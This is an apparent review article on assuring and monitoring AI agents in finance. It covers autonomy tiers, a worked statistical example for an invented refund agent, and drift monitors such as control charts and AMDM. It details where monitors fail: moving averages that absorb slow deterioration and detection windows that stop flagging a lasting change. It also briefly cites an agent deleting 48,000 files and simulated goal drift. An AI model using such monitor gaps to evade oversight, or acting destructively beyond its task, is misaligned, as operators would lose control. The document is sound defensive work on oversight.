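Reclassifying a poorly supervised T2 agent as T3 may also overstate how well it is supervised. A T3 agent asks for help when it is uncertain or when a set trigger occurs. The bank tests whether the agent asks at the right moments, how long a person takes to gain control, and what the agent does in the meantime. An agent designed for T2 may send every case to an analyst without marking the difficult ones. If the analysts have stopped reading the cases, the agent has neither effective review nor a working handover, and U would be a more accurate label until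 the bank has built and tested a handover.

### Assurance levels

Each Profile has an assurance level that shows how strong its evidence is. At Level 1, the bank compiles the Profile from its own documents and settings, and a named owner signs it. Nobody runs the agent, but compiling the Profile can still expose problems, such as a credential that allows changes when the policy specifies read-only access. At Level 2, the bank tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests.

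Each of the four parts of the claim has its own level, and the lowest sets the headline:

headline level = min{L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C}.

Suppose that an independent assessor has tested the alert agent's actions and controls (Level 3), the bank has tested its operating domain (Level 2), and the autonomy tier is supported only by documents (Level 1). The headline is the lowest of these, Level 1. An average would be 2.25 and would hide that nobody had checked whether the analysts read what they approve. The drawback is that the headline doesn't rise when a bank improves anything except its weakest part, though readers can still see the improvement because the Profile lists all four levels.

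The level describes the evidence rather than the agent, so a T4 agent that moves money could have a Level 3 Profile and be much more dangerous than a drafting tool at Level 1. Even at Level 3, the assessor relies partly on the bank, because judging the autonomy tier requires the bank's approval logs.

None of the three levels makes two banks' results comparable. To allow comparison, Hsu and colleagues propose a separate benchmark in which an independent assessor runs agents in a shared environment, using hidden scenarios that change over time. The shared environment would be less realistic than a bank's own, so they record the benchmark result separately and don't let it raise the assurance level. They expect the benchmark to be the most expensive part of the scheme and have not yet decided exactly what it should test.

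### Changes that void a Profile

The alert agent's Profile lasts for one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. Each Profile lists the changes that void it, those that require a partial retest, and those that don't matter. A bank would normally need a new Profile in any of these cases:

- The model or scaffold changes in a way that could alter the behaviour tested.
- The agent moves into a new domain, such as sanctions cases.
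- It gains a more consequential class of action, such as closing cases.
- It gains new access or loses a critical control.
- It can delegate to other agents in new ways.

In another of the paper's examples, an agent at a bank handles payments that have gone wrong. When the vendor releases a new version of the model, the change matches an entry on the list, which suspends the Profile until the bank retests the agent. The bank's governance committee sees the suspension in its inventory the same day.

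This turns the usual advice to retest after a change into a rule with a consequence. The rule works only if the bank learns about the change. A provider could alter a model without announcing it, and a report by the US standards agency NIST explains why such drift is hard to detect in live systems. The one-month limit offers some protection, but a bank with 125 agents would have to renew 1,500 Profiles a year. Hsu and colleagues haven't settled which changes should require a full retest.

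Their list also focuses on the agent, although the T2 claim depends just as much on people. If alerts doubled and the bank hired no more analysts, each analyst would have half as much time per case and could easily start approving reflexively, even though the agent hadn't changed. A bank that relies on human approval should therefore add workload, staff turnover and changes to the review screen to its list.

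### Evidence and independence

The paper presents a design, with no results from any bank. Hsu and colleagues say the next step is empirical, and they set out a five-phase programme with a test of success for each phase. In the first, two institutions have to describe the same agent in the same words. The uncertainty over T0 and T2 for the alert agent suggests this could be difficult, and assessors in earlier studies of security ratings often disagreed. The programme also has stopping points, for example if Level 1 Profiles prove expensive or don't help anyone make decisions. It is not yet known which measures best predict real incidents.

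Three of the six authors, including Hsu, are affiliated with MLCommons, the nonprofit that sponsors the Profile. Hsu and colleagues argue that this sponsorship reduces commercial conflicts of interest. It probably does, and they would accept any Profile that met the standard, no matter whose software produced it. But a nonprofit can still have an interest in its own standard succeeding, and nobody without that interest has yet field-tested what the paper proposes. Much of the detail on autonomy and human approval rests on an MLCommons working group's discussion paper that is available only on request. Publishing it would let outsiders check the reasoning behind the tiers.

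### Agents without a fixed list of tasks

A Profile works best for an agent with a narrow job. The alert agent handles two patterns with a known set of tools, so a bank can list what it may do and test cases at the boundary. An employee's general assistant might summarise a contract and then reconcile accounts, choosing its tools as it goes. The bank can't list in advance every situation the assistant will face, and a domain broad enough to cover them all would be too vague to test.

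Banks are building many agents of this kind on shared platforms. BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its platform, and the payments company Stripe's platform connects agents to more than a thousand skills and tools. Hsu and colleagues agree that a single ordinary Profile for a whole platform would be too broad to mean anything. They propose a Platform Baseline Profile, which sets an upper limit on what any agent on the platform can do instead of listing what the agents will do.

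The platform's software has to enforce a maximum autonomy tier, make all other classes of action unavailable, and prevent each session from accessing data outside its authorised context. It also records the permissions each session actually had. Each agent built on the platform still has its own Profile, which incorporates the platform's guarantees by reference. An independent assessor could verify the platform once, at Level 3, while most of the agents on it had cheap Level 1 Profiles that the platform generated largely automatically.

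This is a good approach to containment. If the software offers no way to move funds, the bank doesn't need to foresee every request that might lead an agent to try. But Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the platform's Profile "says nothing about whether any particular agent's work is good". An agent that never exceeded the ceiling could still give bad advice on a loan or invent a fact in a memo. A bank would still need to define and test a narrower domain for any agent whose output affects customers.

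The ceiling is also hard to verify by testing, because one counterexample disproves it. Suppose a flaw lets one session in a million reach another customer's data. A bank that tested 100,000 ordinary sessions would have a 90% chance of missing it, while a platform that handled 50,000 sessions a day would encounter it about every 20 days. Testers who deliberately look for flaws should do better, but Hsu and colleagues describe such testing at scale as an unsolved problem. They put more weight on how engineers design and build the platform's controls.

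If a shared platform's claim fails, the Profile of every agent that depends on it fails too. A material change to the platform has the same effect, so a routine update could suspend thousands of agents at once, and the bank would be under pressure to call the update immaterial. Hsu and colleagues try to limit this by requiring platforms to track which agents depend on which components, so that an update to one skill voids only the Profiles that rely on it.

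Even a sound platform covers only the agents that the bank controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) argues that governance that is sufficient inside one organisation doesn't carry over to settings where its agents deal with those of others. A Profile has to include what a second agent may do on behalf of the first. However, if a supplier owns the second agent, it could change the agent's model or permissions without the bank knowing, and the Profile would still look valid. The bank could require notice of such changes in its contract with the supplier, but it would have no contract covering an unknown agent on the open internet.

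## Setting numerical limits for a refund agent: a worked example

A bank or clinic can decide which failures to measure and still not know what numbers to accept. The example below shows how to set these limits for an agent that pays refunds at a fictional online shop. Every figure about the shop, its staff and its agent is invented, but refund agents do exist. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services has added them to its customer service product.

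The shop handles 10,000 refunds a month. It draws 200 test tasks at random from last year's requests and runs the agent five times on each. The agent succeeds in 900 of the 1,000 runs.

A severe violation here is a refund to the wrong person. The testers know the right recipient in every task, so software can check every payment. It finds no severe violations. A model judge looks for ordinary violations, such as a refund after the return deadline or a skipped identity check.

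### Repeated runs and the success rate

If the 1,000 runs were independent, the standard error of the 90% success rate would be

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 0.0095.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it would be 90% ± 1.9 points.

But runs of the same task are not independent. If a customer's request is confusing, the agent will probably struggle with it every time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against treating repeated answers to one question as separate observations. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

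The within-task correlation is 0 if runs of a task are independent and 1 if they always have the same result. This example uses 0.5. After one failed run, the next run of that task fails with a probability of 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 55%, compared with 10% if runs were independent.

*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, a guide to experiments on groups of students, gives the standard adjustment, known as the design effect:

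design effect = 1 + correlation × (runs per task − 1) = 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.

The 1,000 runs therefore contain about as much information as 333 independent runs (1,000 / 3). The interval widens to ± 3.2 points, or 86.8% to 93.2%.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran two agents 64 times on each GAIA question and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the agent and the difficulty. Across that range, the shop's interval would be between ± 2.8 and ± 3.8 points. (The same paper also gives a standard error formula that divides by the total number of runs, which is the shortcut Miller warns against.)

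Adding tasks narrows the interval much more than adding runs.

| Tasks × runs per task | Total runs | Effective sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 1 | 200 | 200 | ± 4.2 points |
| 200 × 5 | 1,000 | 333 | ± 3.2 points |
| 200 × 10 | 2,000 | 364 | ± 3.1 points |
| 400 × 5 | 2,000 | 667 | ± 2.3 points |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | ± 1.9 points |

The last design is the most precise for its cost, but one run per task can't show how consistent the agent is, so it can't be used to calculate measures such as pass^k. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) found that repeating a run with the same settings changed whether the agent finished in 42% of the configurations they tested, and that they needed about five runs to compare configurations reliably. Five runs on each of 200 tasks is a reasonable compromise.

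The right interval also depends on whether the goal is to measure accuracy on a fixed set of test questions or on the wider population of similar questions, a distinction Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication. The interval is ± 1.3 points for these exact 200 tasks, where only variation between runs matters, and ± 3.2 points for next month's customers. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, a more elaborate statistical model can narrow the second interval, but only with extra assumptions about the data. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments by March 31 on broader draft guidance that also covers agents.

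To get an interval without estimating the correlation, the shop can draw 200 tasks at random from its test, allowing repeats and keeping all five runs of each, and recalculate the success rate. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of rule violations, uses this method with its 97 scenarios. It resamples whole scenarios because each one has two variants, which are probably correlated. The shop should likewise group any tasks that are variants of one request.

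*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual "plus or minus" interval with fewer than a few hundred data points. The shop's sample is close to that size. A common alternative, the Wilson interval, gives 86.3% to 92.8%, so the choice of interval matters little for the success rate. It matters much more for severe violations, because the usual formula gives 0% ± 0 when the sample contains none.

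### The rule of three

If each run has a probability *r* of a severe violation, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − *r*)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *r*)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so

*r* ≈ 3 / n.

This is the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as a regulatory requirement in drug safety for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a more general formula that allows other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6 / n.

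With 1,000 independent runs, the upper limit is 0.3%. Clustering raises it.

| Assumption about runs of one task | Effective sample | Upper limit | Severe violations in 10,000 refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 333 | 0.9% | 90 |
| Identical | 200 | 1.5% | 150 |

The shop can't tell which row is right, because it has no violations in its data to show whether they are more or less correlated than ordinary failures. The last row is the most cautious. As *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out, measuring several members of a group adds nothing if they are all identical. The rest of the example uses 0.9%.

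These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the shop needs 3 / 0.0001, or 30,000, clean independent runs. With five runs per task and the same correlation, it needs 90,000. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 could still fail this test, because it would have a 26% chance of at least one severe violation in 30,000 independent runs.

A low violation rate per refund can still lead to violations over a month. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates that 1,000 unattended actions with a 0.5% failure rate have a 99.3% chance of at least one failure. If the agent misdirected 1 refund in 10,000, the shop would have a 63% chance of at least one misdirected refund each month.

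If staff must approve each refund during a trial and they reject the bad ones, a clean record is partly evidence about the staff, as *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* also argues. The shop should therefore count every refund the agent proposed, including those that staff rejected. Ten clean approvals would also prove very little, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

### Harder tests for rare failures

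Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that clean tests provide good evidence about common failures but almost none about very rare ones. Kaur proposes tests that better distinguish unsafe systems from safe ones, rather than bigger tests. In one illustration, a test elicits harm from an unsafe system 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. A single clean result from that test provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean ordinary prompts when the harm rate is 1 in 1,000.

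For the refund agent, such a test could use callers who impersonate customers and ask for payment to a new card. Testing these calls is a better use of the shop's money than testing thousands more routine requests. The shop should record the results separately from those for ordinary requests.

Model developers have more advanced methods. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the queries most likely to cause bad behaviour, and its forecasts can cover up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines steering a model with classical methods for estimating rare events. But even OpenAI's simulation of real use loses precision when events are rare enough, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). A shop is unlikely to do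 better, so it needs to limit what a severe violation can cost.

### Correcting for the model judge

The judge flags 40 of the 1,000 runs, or 4%, for ordinary violations. Tests against human verdicts show that it catches 80% of violating runs and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. If *v* is the true share of violating runs, then

0.04 = 0.80*v* + 0.02(1 − *v*).

Solving for *v* gives a general formula:

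*v* = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate) = 0.02 / 0.78 = 2.6%.

After correcting for the judge's errors, we estimate that about 26 runs contain a violation. The judge catches about 20 of them, misses five or six, and flags about 20 clean runs by mistake. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978, and gives a confidence interval for it.

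The interval has to allow for uncertainty about the judge as well as the agent. Suppose people labelled 100 violating runs and 500 clean ones to measure the judge's errors. With the effective sample of 333, Lee and colleagues' formula gives an interval from zero to about 6%. The false alarm rate matters most. The estimate would be 3.8% if that rate were 1% instead of 2%, and 1.3% if it were 3%. Lee and colleagues advise labelling a small pilot sample first, then adding labels where they narrow the interval most, which here means labelling more clean runs.

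With only 40 flagged runs, the shop can have people read them all and get a more precise estimate. If they confirm about 20 violations, dividing by the catch rate of 80% gives nearly the same estimate as before, but the result no longer depends on the false alarm rate. The interval narrows to roughly 1% to 5%.

The formula is unreliable with a poor judge because it divides by the difference between the catch rate and the false alarm rate, which is small for such a judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this difference can depend on which model the judge is grading. When one judge graded answers to biology questions, the difference was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for another. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same correction for two models made the better one look worse. The shop therefore needs new human labels when it changes the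 agent's model, even if it keeps the same judge.

If the shop had no software check, the judge's misses would also raise the upper limit for severe violations. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends relying on a count of zero only after asking how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse effects. If the judge caught 80% of severe violations, the upper limit would rise from 0.9% to 0.9% / 0.8, or about 1.1%.

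### Comparing the agent with staff and the existing process

Staff attempt the same 200 tasks once each and complete 184, or 92%. Miller recommends comparing scores task by task, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both staff and the agent. If the correlation between their scores is 0.4, the interval for the two-point gap narrows from ± 5.0 to ± 3.9 points. The agent could be anywhere from about six points worse than staff to two points better.

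The existing process includes supervisors as well as staff. An audit finds that staff commit ordinary violations in 3% of refunds and that supervisors correct half of these, leaving violations in 1.5% of refunds. The agent's violation rate of 2.6% is therefore better than that of staff working alone but worse than that of the process it would replace.

The shop knows of two severe violations among last year's 120,000 refunds, both misdirected payments. That is a rate of 1 in 60,000, though others may have gone unreported. The shop would need 180,000 independent runs without a severe violation to show that the agent is at least as good.

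Converting the rates into money makes it easier to weigh them against each other. This is the product of likelihood and severity that Rabanser and colleagues use, with severity in dollars:

expected monthly loss = refunds per month × rate × average cost.

The shop estimates that a failed request costs $5 in staff time and an ordinary violation costs $25. A misdirected refund costs $200, which is the average payment of $150 plus $50 to correct the mistake.

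| Monthly cost | Existing process | Agent, no severe violations | Agent, severe violations at 0.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling | $35,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Failed requests | $4,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Ordinary violations | $3,750 | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Severe violations | $33 | $0 | $18,000 |
| Total | $42,783 | $19,500 | $37,500 |

The agent is cheaper than the existing process even with severe violations at 0.9%. At the more cautious limit of 1.5%, it would be more expensive, at $49,500. The decision therefore depends largely on violations that nobody has seen, so the shop could justify spending a lot on better tests or tighter permissions.

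The costs per violation are also uncertain. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for policies their chatbots invent. One such case could cost far more than $25.

An expected loss also doesn't show how losses cluster. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* (2026) describes insurers' concern that one shared model could cause many losses at once. If a faulty update misdirected every refund for a day, the shop would pay about $50,000 to the wrong people, more than the existing process costs in a month.

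### A floor, a warning level and a refund limit

The shop's staff have time to redo at most one in five of the agent's refunds, so the shop sets a floor of 80% for the success rate. The lower end of the 95% interval must be above this floor, so that a weak agent is unlikely to pass a small test by luck. The agent passes because its lower end is 86.8%. A single severe violation in the tests also blocks release.

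**Warning level.** The shop can retest the agent on the same 200 tasks, so differences between tasks cancel out. An unchanged agent's score would then stay within 1.9 points of the baseline in about 95% of retests. The shop sets the warning level at 88%, which an unchanged agent would fall below about 2% of the time. A score below 88% leads to an investigation, and the shop withdraws the agent if it breaches the floor. (Alarms based on live refunds need different sums, because every request is new.)

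**Refund limit.** The shop is willing to risk $7,000 a month on misdirected refunds, but the upper limit of 0.9% implies $18,000. It could cut this by running many more tests or by restricting the agent to small refunds. Of its 10,000 monthly refunds, 7,000 are for $60 or less. With a $60 limit, a misdirected refund costs at most $110, including the $50 to put things right, so the expected loss is at most

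7,000 × 0.009 × $110 = $6,930.

This assumes that the 0.9% limit also holds for small refunds. If only 140 of the 200 test tasks involved small refunds, those tasks alone would support a limit of about 1.3% and an expected loss of $9,900. The shop should then add small-refund tasks or lower the $60 limit.

Staff handle anything larger. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends that agents pass high-risk decisions such as large refunds to people, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*. The shop's payment software has to enforce the limit, which should apply to the total refunded on each order so that the agent can't pay a $200 refund in four parts. A second limit, $10,000 a day across all the agent's refunds, would cap the daily loss from a faulty update while leaving room for a normal day's total of about $7,000.

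### Situations missing from the tests

None of these calculations covers requests that the tests don't represent. Because the shop drew its 200 tasks at random from last year's requests, it can use the rule of three to estimate how common a missed kind of request could have been. A kind that appears in none of the tasks could still make up as much as 3 / 200, or 1.5%, of refunds, which is 150 a month.

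Random sampling gives no such limit for new kinds of request. Suppose the shop starts selling gift orders, in which the buyer and the recipient are different people, and these grow to 5% of refunds. If the agent pays the wrong person in a tenth of them, it will misdirect 50 refunds a month. Even 30,000 error-free runs on last year's requests would not have revealed this problem. The shop should send gift order refunds to staff until it has tested the agent on them.

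Fraud is also hard to include because last year's cases involved attempts to fool people, and fraudsters will now try to fool the agent. If one finds a message that works, others can copy it, so the rate of misdirected refunds could rise suddenly even if the agent hasn't changed. The costs above also leave out harm that a refund limit can't contain, such as telling a stranger what a customer bought.

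### The baseline record

The shop puts the results on one page, along with the conditions under which they hold.

| Item | Entry (all invented) |
|---|---|
| Versions | Model 4.1, scaffold 2.3, instructions of November 20, judge 1.2 |
| Permissions | Read orders; pay refunds of up to $60 per order and $10,000 a day in total |
| Task mix | 200 of last year's requests, drawn at random, with five runs each |
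| Not tested | Gift orders, fraud aimed at the agent |
| Success rate | 90% (95% interval 86.8% to 93.2%, assuming a within-task correlation of 0.5) |
| Severe violations | None in 1,000 runs (upper limit 0.9%) |
| Ordinary violations | 2.6% after correction (roughly 1% to 5%) |
| Judge | Catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of clean runs, based on 600 human labels |
| Comparators | Staff: 92% success. Existing process: 1.5% ordinary violations, two known severe violations in 120,000 refunds |
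| Floors | Lower end of the success interval above 80%; no severe violations in tests |
| Warning level | Success rate below 88% in a retest |
| Retest triggers | Any change to the model, scaffold, instructions, tools or permissions; a new return policy; a new kind of order; three months since the last test |
| Judge recalibration | Any change to the judge or the agent's model |

A change to the instructions should trigger a retest even when the model stays the same. In Wiedmann and colleagues' main experiments, the information given to the agent affected results more than the size of the model did. Asking the agent to check its own answer barely changed how it checked, but giving it a dedicated checking tool changed this substantially. If the shop responds to a warning by adding "check the recipient carefully" to the instructions, it should rerun the tests before assuming the problem has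 gone.

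## Monitoring a deployed agent against its baseline

A retest uses tasks with known answers, but in live work nobody knows the right result in advance. To check whether an agent still matches its baseline, an operator has to watch ordinary runs and decide which changes are large enough to act on.

*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) proposes an algorithm that looks for unusual values and unusual combinations of values. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) starts from the more basic problem that badly connected parts can make an agent's measurements misleading.

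### A fixed limit for one metric

The simplest alarm is a control chart, which factories have used since the 1920s. The operator plots a measure at regular intervals and investigates when it crosses a limit. Suppose an agent broke rules in 2% of runs before release and now completes 500 runs a day. If the runs are independent, the daily violation rate has a standard deviation of

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 500) = 0.0063, or 0.63 percentage points.

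A limit three standard deviations above the baseline is 2% + 3 × 0.63%, or about 3.9%. The agent normally commits about 10 violations a day, and 20 would trigger the alarm.

An unchanged agent would set off this alarm on about 0.3% of days, or roughly once a year. If its true violation rate doubled to 4%, the alarm would go off on about half of all days, so the operator would usually know within two days. If the rate rose to 3%, the alarm would take about eight days on average to go off.

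More frequent checks bring more false alarms. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025), a study of temperature readings in a factory, gives the standard figure of one false alarm in about 370 checks for a chart with limits on both sides. The factory made 30 checks an hour, so it would get a false alarm about every 12 hours. In practice, the charts would have stopped production far more often than the factory's own rules did.

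Agents can have the same problem, because violations often come in clusters. A confusing sales promotion, for example, might produce dozens of similar requests in one day. If the daily rate had a standard deviation of 1 percentage point instead of 0.63, an unchanged agent would cross the 3.9% limit about 11 times a year. Estimating this variation from a supervised trial is safer than relying on the formula alone. If a model judge finds the violations in live use, the 2% baseline should also be the rate that the judge flags, so that both figures contain the same kinds of error.

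### Ranges that adapt

Shukla's algorithm, Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Monitoring (AMDM), replaces the fixed limit with a range that moves. It takes about 15 metrics and measures how many standard deviations each one is from its recent average. It then combines them into scores for five areas: capability, robustness, safety, human factors and economic impact. For each area, it keeps an exponentially weighted moving average:

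new average = λ × latest score + (1 − λ) × old average.

With the default λ of 0.25, the latest score makes up 25% of the average, the one before it 19%, and the one before that 14%. The alarm goes off when the latest score is too many standard deviations from the average.

In the published steps, AMDM updates the average before comparing the new score with it, so the average has already moved a quarter of the way towards that score. A score must therefore jump four standard deviations from the old average to reach a limit of three. The paper's default settings don't include a value for this limit.

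A moving range suits measures that change for harmless reasons. If customers write longer messages before Christmas, the cost of each run will rise, and a fixed limit might raise an alarm every day until January.

A moving average is a poor baseline for violations because it can adjust to a slow deterioration and hide it. Suppose the violation rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.05 percentage points a day. A moving average with a λ of 0.25 trails the current rate by only 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2 points, which is far too little to trigger an alarm. After 100 days the agent breaks rules in 7% of runs, yet each day still looks normal compared with the days just before it. A fixed limit of 3.9% would very probably have triggered an alarm within the first month.

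Monitors that compare each value with a window of recent ones can also stop detecting a sudden change, even if it lasts. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) calls this limit a "finite detection horizon". The change stands out only until the window has filled with values recorded after it. AMDM's default window is 80 observations, so an operator who missed the first alarms might not get any more.

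Shukla writes that the moving average responds well to gradual drift. In a simulation of such drift, AMDM caught 90% of cases with a false positive rate of 10%. But this detection can only work if the drift is fast compared with how quickly the average updates. Shukla advises operators to calibrate the system during a "quiet period" of normal operation. The figures from that period could serve as a fixed reference, as long as nobody overwrites them.

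An operator can get the benefit of averaging without a moving range by comparing the average itself with the release baseline. Averaging with a λ of 0.25 reduces random variation to √(0.25 / 1.75), or 38%, of its original size. The limit for the 2% agent then falls from 3.9% to 2.7%, and detecting a rise to 3% typically takes about five days instead of eight.

### Unusual combinations

Suppose a refund agent pays more refunds and does more identity checks on busy days, and the two counts have a correlation of 0.8. One day, refunds are two standard deviations above their average and identity checks are two below. Neither count crosses a limit of three standard deviations, but the agent may have started paying people without checking who they are.

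AMDM looks for such combinations with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how metrics normally move together. For two metrics that are z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from their averages, with correlation ρ, the squared distance is

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

On this day, D² = (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 40. If both counts had been two standard deviations above average, D² would have been (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36, or 4.4. With two metrics, a limit of 9.2 gives a false alarm rate of 1%, so only the first combination triggers the alarm. The gap between the two scores normally has a standard deviation of 0.63, so this day's gap of 4 is more than six standard deviations.

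*Multivariate Control Charts*, a textbook chapter, explains that false alarms add up across separate charts when the measures are independent. When the measures are correlated, separate charts can miss a real change, as they would here. A joint distance has one false alarm rate however many metrics it covers.

But this check measures how unusual a day was, not how bad, so a day with far fewer violations than usual could also trigger it. It also doesn't identify which metric moved, so AMDM calculates how much each area contributed. In Shukla's simulations, capability and robustness contributed most when an agent departed from its goal, while safety and human factors contributed most when it gave false or toxic responses.

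The usual limits for the joint distance also assume that the metrics are roughly normally distributed. The daily count of severe violations isn't, because it is zero on almost every day. Severe violations therefore need a separate rule, under which a single case triggers a response.

### Simulated and field evidence for AMDM

Shukla tested AMDM on simulated records of agents that modernised software, checked data and wrote credit memos. The simulations included goal drift (an agent departing from its specification), safety violations, sudden drops in users' trust and jumps in cost. The results for goal drift are averages over ten simulations.

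| Method | Detection delay | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | 12.3 seconds | 4.5% |
| Moving averages only | 9.8 seconds | 2.8% |
| Joint distance only | 10.1 seconds | 3.1% |
| AMDM (both) | 5.6 seconds | 0.9% |

The 0.9% is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report what share of the goal drift AMDM caught at that setting. When AMDM caught 95% of all the anomalies, its false positive rate was 7.5%, compared with 18.6% for fixed limits. The reported delays are inconsistent. Shukla writes that AMDM was 2.3 to 3.9 seconds faster than fixed limits across the types of anomaly, but the gap in the table is 6.7 seconds. AMDM did better than the alternatives in every comparison, but the size of its advantage is unclear.

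The field data are two weeks of logs from an assistant for office workers, with 8,400 events. Two people labelled the anomalies and agreed closely. The paper gives no separate delay or false positive rate for these logs, so the evidence that AMDM works comes almost entirely from simulations. The logs average 600 events a day, so a 1% false alarm rate would produce about six false alarms a day if the operator checked every event.

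A delay of a few seconds matters when an agent is already doing damage. The Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files removed nearly 480 a second. At that rate, it would delete about 2,700 files before an alarm at 5.6 seconds and about 5,900 before one at 12.3 seconds.

There is also little field evidence on how much agents deteriorate. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects a 42% fall in task success and 3.2 times as much human intervention. These figures come from simulation too, so an operator can't use them to estimate how many alarms will be real.

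### Faults that hide other faults

Boston and colleagues argue that agents often enter production before developers have properly connected their parts. Their method measures three dimensions of an agent's work:

- **Quality:** whether the result is correct.
- **Suitability:** whether the agent worked in an appropriate way, for example by following instructions and carrying out required checks.
- **Efficiency:** whether the result was worth the time, computing cost and human review.

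Monitors also differ in scope. A within-run monitor examines one run, for instance by comparing its documents, while a cross-run monitor compares a run with others. A structural monitor checks the connections between parts, such as whether every document on the initial list reaches the later stages.

The researchers tested the method on a system that reviews a company's records for unrecorded debts. They generated sets of ten documents for 120 fictional manufacturers. For 100 of the companies, the system processed one clean set and one set with a planted error, such as a wrong total or an impossible date. The other 20 companies had only a clean set, for a total of 220 runs.

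The system had two known defects. It read every document as an invoice, and its document comparison component received nothing to compare. It reported none of the planted errors.

| Scope of monitor | Findings | Variation between runs | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-run | 10,136 | 0.02 | All marginal |
| Cross-run | 97 | 1.25 | 74 marginal, 23 critical |
| Structural | 220 | 0.00 | All critical |

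The third column is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the number of findings per run divided by the mean. Nearly all the within-run findings came from one monitor, which averaged 45.7 per run with a standard deviation of 1.0. Such regularity suggests a built-in fault, and here the cause was the invoice template. The cross-run findings varied much more, which suggests a problem that depends on the case. An operator can calculate this variation without knowing the right answers, so it is useful for monitoring a deployed agent.

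A faulty monitor can also produce consistent findings. The simulator counted hidden files that Mac computers create, so the expected number of documents was 20 instead of ten. As a result, the structural monitor reported one critical finding in every run, although the system had processed all ten real documents. Boston and colleagues disclose this in a footnote, but in their discussion they still describe the findings as evidence of dropped documents.

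They had also expected variation to separate runs with planted errors from clean ones, but it didn't. They conclude that the system's defects hid the errors. This is plausible because a system that reads a bank statement as an invoice is unlikely to notice a wrong date in it. But they didn't repeat the test with the defects repaired, so it is unknown whether the monitors would have found the errors. They describe the later stages of their approach (error detection and long-term reliability tracking) as predictions.

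A monitor can also miss an outlier because no value in a small group can reach its threshold. One efficiency monitor had a threshold of three standard deviations from the average within a run. If nine documents take one minute each and the tenth takes an hour, the tenth is only 2.85 standard deviations above the average, because it raises both the average and the standard deviation. That is the highest score possible in a group of ten. The published totals include no findings from this monitor. For comparisons between runs, Boston and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving each run out of its own reference group.

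### Triage by failure mode and effects analysis

Someone has to decide which of the more than 10,000 findings a person should read. Boston and colleagues adapt failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from industries such as aerospace. Engineers list the ways a system can fail and traditionally rate each by severity, frequency and ease of detection. Boston and colleagues instead use severity, probability and exposure, which covers how much of the system a failure affects and for how long. Their four severity levels come from a US military standard.

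| Level | Effect of the failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Undermines the whole process | Stop automated work and escalate immediately |
| Critical | Makes a result materially wrong or misses something significant | A person reviews it before anyone relies on the output |
| Marginal | Leaves a worse but usable result | Check samples periodically |
| Negligible | Has almost no effect | Handle automatically or defer |

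The experiment routed findings by severity alone, which the designers had largely assigned to each monitor in advance. Software sent all 243 critical findings to people and the 10,210 marginal ones to automated tracking, which cut the number people had to read by a factor of 43. Of the critical findings, 220 were false leads from the hidden files, leaving 23.

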